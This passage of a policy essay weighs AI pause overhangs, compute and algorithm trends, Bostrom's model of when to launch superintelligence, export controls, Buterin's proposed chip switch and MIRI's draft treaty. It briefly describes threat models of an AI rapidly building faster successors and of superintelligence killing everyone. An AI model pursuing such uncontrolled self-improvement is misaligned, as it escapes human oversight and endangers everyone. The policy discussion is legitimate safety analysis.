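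Even in the last row, the pause doesn't make any system arrive earlier. A system that would have arrived in year three now arrives in year five at the earliest, which gives people two more years to prepare for it, and a system due in year seven arrives on time. People do lose the chance to get used to each generation of AI before the next one appears. So an overhang can make a pause less useful than it looks without making it worse than no pause.

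To show that a pause would make things worse, a critic has to argue that developers would use up the surplus computing power very quickly afterwards, and that the lost experience with intermediate systems matters more than the delay. If the takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause, and developers need two years after the pause to build data centres and work through successive training runs, the pause hasn't reduced the time people have with advanced systems.

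### Would progress catch up?

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman named four considerations that bear on this question. The first is whether a company that stops and restarts would catch up with where it would have been, or just continue at its old rate. He expects something in between, and asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done an equally large training run in 2018. The second is whether and how the restriction ends. If it lasts and nobody can evade it, the surplus computing power stays unused. If governments lift it gradually, there is no sudden jump.

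His third consideration is that AI progress makes further progress easier. Better models help with research and bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, so a company that has paused has fewer resources for catching up. The fourth is how bad late but rapid progress would be compared with steady progress. Stein-Perlman is closer to OpenAI on this point, because he thinks that time is especially valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous and that rushing through that stage would be bad. But he calls the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang and so harms safety "far too strong".

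Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), looking for cases where something external had stopped a technology, its main input had kept improving, and progress had then quickly returned to the old trend. He found no good example. The land speed record came closest. It stalled in 1939 with the Second World War and didn't improve significantly until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it. Two years of very rapid gains followed, but they didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stopped. The capacity of optical cables did pause and catch up, but it paused because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, not because of anything external.

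Heninger suggests several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences announced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. A ban also scares off investors and students. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, that input will improve more slowly too. Nuclear power's advocates hope that looser regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that would occur if costs caught up with their 1960s trend once the rules were loosened.

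A reader replied at AI Impacts that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. The land speed record gives this reply some support, since engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft and didn't depend on demand from car racing. AI now accounts for much of the demand for the chips it uses, so a ban on all AI would hurt chipmakers badly, but a ban on large training runs would hurt them much less because customers would still want to run existing models. Heninger's search is a good reason not to assume full catch-up by default, but few of his cases are similar enough to a training ban to rule it out.

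Progress without a pause might not be smooth either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computing power to run, but might still discover algorithms and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand much faster successors. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they see plenty of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human being uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also doubt that engineers would learn to build safe AIs by meeting smarter and smarter ones as fast as possible. This is a strong objection to racing ahead to use up the hardware, but a pause overhang could still be harmful, because a large jump after a pause could also cross one of the intelligence thresholds discussed earlier.

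### Trouble before the pause ends

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause could do harm. One is that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that ending it sets off explosive and riskier advances. In a more extreme case he describes, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous models or superintelligence on consumer-grade hardware, and nobody can govern their development any longer.

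This danger remains even if nobody lifts the pause. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes $1 billion of compute, and an amateur can spend $10,000. At the rates in the table, cheaper chips and better algorithms together would close that gap in a little over eight years, while cheaper chips alone would take about 33 years. We can't rely on trends to hold for that long, but the comparison suggests that a long pause needs limits on algorithm research even more than limits on chips.

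Rival countries would have trouble sustaining a pause much sooner. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long such an agreement can last if compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have 16 times as much compute to cheat with. The leader would have less time to respond, so both sides would have to pay for more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

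In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. If both sides also do verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8. All three are well short of five years. The figures come from invented payoffs, so they aren't forecasts, and compute might grow more slowly once large training runs are illegal. The mechanism is still plausible, and it gives the parties to a pause a reason to restrict chips as well, because in the model compute growth shortens the time left to respond.

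### Which pauses escape the objection?

A pause is most likely to make things worse if it bans large training runs until a fixed date without restricting chips or algorithm research. A ban on releasing new models has a similar problem, because companies could keep training in private and the public might then encounter several generations of AI at once.

Lifting the limit gradually avoids the jump, as long as developers obey the limit. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises over time, or safety audits of training runs. OpenAI said in 2023 that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models.

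The surplus could even be useful under such a rule. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a developer that spends a year on safety research while its compute quadruples. It can then follow its original development path a year late, using one eighth of its compute instead of half, and devote much of the rest to safety. In one of Gan's scenarios, such a policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, though the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The policy also requires the developer to keep to its old pace when it has the chips to go faster, and a developer with a close rival would be tempted to speed up.

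Limits on algorithm research and on chips reduce the surplus, so they help even if the pause ends suddenly or someone cheats. In the table, stopping algorithm research while chip purchases continue cuts the jump from five years of ordinary progress to about three, and stopping the growth in purchases as well cuts it to nine months. Stein-Perlman adds that the objection doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, because they leave no unused capacity. An indefinite pause has no planned end and so no planned jump, but it gets harder to enforce every year if chips and algorithms keep improving.

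## Should anyone try to slow hardware, and could they?

Bostrom's conclusion that faster hardware is probably bad depends on counting future generations. He thinks faster hardware seems desirable from the person-affecting perspective, which counts only people who exist already or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Without a cure for ageing, almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could probably provide that cure, so anyone who dies shortly before it arrives misses a very long life. Extinction is still terrible on this view, but only because it harms the people alive at the time.

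In note 31, Bostrom supposes that 1% of people die each year and that the transition carries a 20% risk of extinction. Bringing it forward by a year might then be worth raising that risk to 21%. (The exact break-even is nearer 20.8%, because the people who would otherwise have died that year still face the risk of extinction.) Bostrom adds that most people's own chance of dying in the next year is well below 1%, since most deaths occur among the old and frail. If people voted each year on whether to wait another year for a one-point cut in the risk, a majority would always vote to wait. Nobody would ever build the superintelligence, even though everyone agreed that building it at some point would be better.

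### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out the person-affecting side. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a risky operation. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The 1,400 figure assumes they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is below 97%, building it immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never building it. That threshold would fall to 33% if superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60.

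Few people who want to slow AI want to wait forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. Let *r* be the continuous rate at which the risk falls, *m₀* the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m₁* the rate after it (1/1,400). To maximise expected years of life, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

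(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table applies this formula to a risk that starts at 50%.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if research works very quickly, and waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if research hardly helps. From the impersonal perspective, the 10% row is very different. The best wait is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%, assuming a background risk of 0.1% a year and no discounting.

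Even in this model, faster chips aren't always good for existing people. Suppose competition forces developers to launch AGI as soon as they can, and faster chips move the launch from year eight to year five. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, the earlier launch lowers a person's chance of living to see a good outcome from about 64% to 62%. If the risk starts at 20%, the chance rises from 75% to 78%. The person-affecting case for faster hardware therefore holds only if the risk is already moderate or someone can delay the launch once AGI is possible.

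Bostrom expects safety research to advance very quickly in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow again after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strengthens the case for faster chips only if the pause happens. Bostrom hopes somebody will be able to pause, and he finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to do so by using up its own lead, but he concedes that the leaders are currently only a few months ahead.

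His constant death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, compared with 2.5% in the model. With the lower rate, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of nine. That is too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the true answer is probably more than nine years.

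One reader objected that besides years of good life for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending the person-affecting stance as the whole of ethics, and that concern for ageing parents pulls in the opposite direction from concern for children. His reply doesn't answer the point about the world ending. Someone who cares equally about humanity's survival and their own would accept only half as much extra risk for a year's haste, or about 0.4 percentage points in the example from note 31.

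Another reader pointed out that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom admits that this could matter a lot. He says waiting 50 years for AGI might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

The paper leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, so it doesn't retract Bostrom's 2014 conclusion about hardware. Bostrom says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

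### Slowing one technology and not another

Someone who counts future generations still needs a reason to think that holding back a technology can help. Bostrom's reason is differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce risk. He introduced the term in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes and discusses in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Superintelligence was then among the technologies Bostrom wanted early, because it would help with dangers such as nanotechnology. By 2014 he thought a later date would probably be safer, though he still preferred superintelligence to come before nanotechnology. So the principle alone doesn't determine which technologies to slow.

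A common objection is that steering technology is futile, because if one country gives up a useful invention, another will develop it. Bostrom remarks that scientists almost never use this argument against an increase in their own funding, although it would equally imply that the extra money was wasted. He suspects self-serving bias, but also suggests a more respectable explanation. A technology may bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the whole world. If the harm will come anyway, a government may as well take the benefit. Competition over chips is much like this, if Bostrom is right about the danger.

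He then grants most of the objection by supposing that every important capability will eventually arrive as long as research continues, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Research might not continue, especially if a catastrophe ends it. And even if everything does arrive, people can still influence when it arrives, who develops it and under what conditions. Bostrom's argument about hardware depends only on when it arrives, so a delay would be enough.

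Links between technologies complicate matters. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another, either because the second requires the first or because it is an obvious next step. His example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain in software. Someone might fund brain research because they think emulation is safer than ordinary AI, but the research could first produce AI that uses some of the brain's methods without its human motives. He thinks this would probably be worse than either emulation or ordinary AI.

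Slowing chip progress would affect almost everything in computing. The same processors can train a dangerous model, help researchers look inside it, and run the software that defends a hospital's network against it. Slower chips therefore help only if they delay dangerous AI more than they hold back the work that protects against it. For example, if slower chips delayed AI's arrival from ten years away to twelve, more safety research would be done before then only if the research lost less than one sixth of its speed. A 10% loss of speed would leave 8% more research done by the time AI arrived, while a 25% loss would leave 10% less.

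Slower hardware would only slightly delay work on laws and institutions and the theoretical research that Bostrom had in mind in 2014. It would cause longer delays to experiments on large models and to safety research done by AI systems themselves. The more safety depends on such experiments, the less it would gain from slower hardware.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. Their model is climate policy, in which governments promote low-emission technologies without having to ask people to give up energy. Applying the principle requires foreseeing what a technology will do and changing when it arrives relative to others. According to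 the paper, both are sometimes possible, and the principle can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is encouraging for chips, which are already widespread. A lower-risk substitute for current chips might be a processor that does the same work but lets inspectors check where it is or what it is doing.

Foresight is the harder requirement, as Nielsen shows with a list of disputed cases. A missile shield sounds defensive, but it could make a first strike more tempting by weakening the enemy's ability to retaliate. Some well-informed people told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions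 from the lambs". Chips are a particularly bad case, because the same chip can be used for good one day and harm the next. This favours controls on what people do with chips over a general slowdown, provided that anyone can enforce them.

### How much leverage is there?

Bostrom thought in 2014 that it was hard to influence hardware progress much. In a note on brain emulation, he wrote that promoting hardware would hardly matter either, because large commercial interests were already driving it. Those interests are far larger now, so his point about the pace of chip improvement still looks right. But governments can also try to limit the number of chips or their use, and on recent trends the number of chips matters much more than how fast they improve. In the toy model with current growth rates, powerful AI arrives after 5.2 years. It would arrive about seven months later if chips stopped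 getting cheaper for the same performance, and more than five years later if the build-out stopped instead.

The industry also has bottlenecks. In 2002 Bostrom argued that no ban on a commercially valuable technology could be watertight, but he made an exception for technologies that need rare materials or large factories. Advanced chips need some of the world's most expensive factories. Those factories depend on the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is enormous, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to match it.

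Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. A lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never got a complete ban, but they probably made some kinds of reactor so expensive that nobody developed them. Commercial potential depends partly on what governments and the public will accept. An imperfect limit on chips could still delay hardware progress, and Bostrom's argument requires only a delay.

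#### Export controls

The United States already uses these bottlenecks. Starting in 2018, it pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of the best AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. But in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

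Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which a ban on sales to China doesn't prevent. US policymakers have therefore tried to extend the controls to remote access.

Controls like these can give a government considerable leverage over a rival's computing power without necessarily slowing hardware progress. The equipment rules hold back chipmaking in China, but Nvidia and its suppliers, who set the pace, can keep improving their products. As long as developers elsewhere want every chip they can get, most chips that Nvidia can't sell in China go to other customers. Controls on remote access limit only certain companies' use of chips. Together, these controls reduce the world's total computing power mainly to the extent that Chinese factories make fewer or worse chips and that Nvidia invests less because it has lost a market.

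Export controls on chips are meant to secure national advantage, and their effect on safety could go either way. A longer American lead would give the leading developer time for the late pause that Bostrom recommends, but the developer could equally use the extra chips to go faster. The controls also give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can influence, which would make a later agreement on chips harder to enforce. Bostrom says that governments adopt export restrictions for other reasons, but that the restrictions probably slow AI a little. He thinks it would be useful to know whether that side effect is good or bad, and in 2014 he gave much the same reason for asking whether faster hardware progress is good or bad.

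#### A switch for the world's chips

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more direct measure in his essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He wants governments to be able to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. He would resort to this only if milder measures, such as making AI users and developers liable for harm, looked insufficient. In one version, each industrial-scale AI chip would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off only one country's machines.

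Buterin's proposal limits the use of chips but would let companies keep making and improving them. If the computing power in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a 90% cut would set developers back about 1.4 years and a 99% cut about 2.9 years, though they would keep their better algorithms. The cut would also slow safety experiments and everything else that runs on the same machines.

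The main objection is that the switch has to be built into the chips before anyone needs it. Chips already in data centres don't have one, and a government that expected to want an exemption could make its own chips without one. The three bodies would also have to agree on when the critical moment had come. Because the cut is temporary and leaves complete machines idle, ending it all at once would release a pause overhang.

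#### A treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 anywhere international inspectors can't monitor. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

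Monitoring large clusters helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly exceed the limit. But the training limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If software became 2.8 times as efficient each year, a legal training run three years from now would match one 22 times as large today. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and on better AI hardware.

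This makes the treaty the only one of these proposals meant to slow chip improvement directly. It would also limit how chips are used and probably reduce their number, because few companies would build a giant data centre that they couldn't use to train a better model.

Its breadth also makes it hard to achieve and risky to enforce. Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent, since AI development couldn't continue anywhere else, and that the enforcement system might drift towards global totalitarianism. With looser enforcement, development could continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. A permanent ban would be a disaster from the person-affecting perspective if superintelligence is the only realistic cure for ageing, and from the impersonal perspective it would give up most of what Bostrom hopes the future could contain. Yudkowsky and Soares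 accept a delay of any length because they think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. MIRI's researchers think their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.
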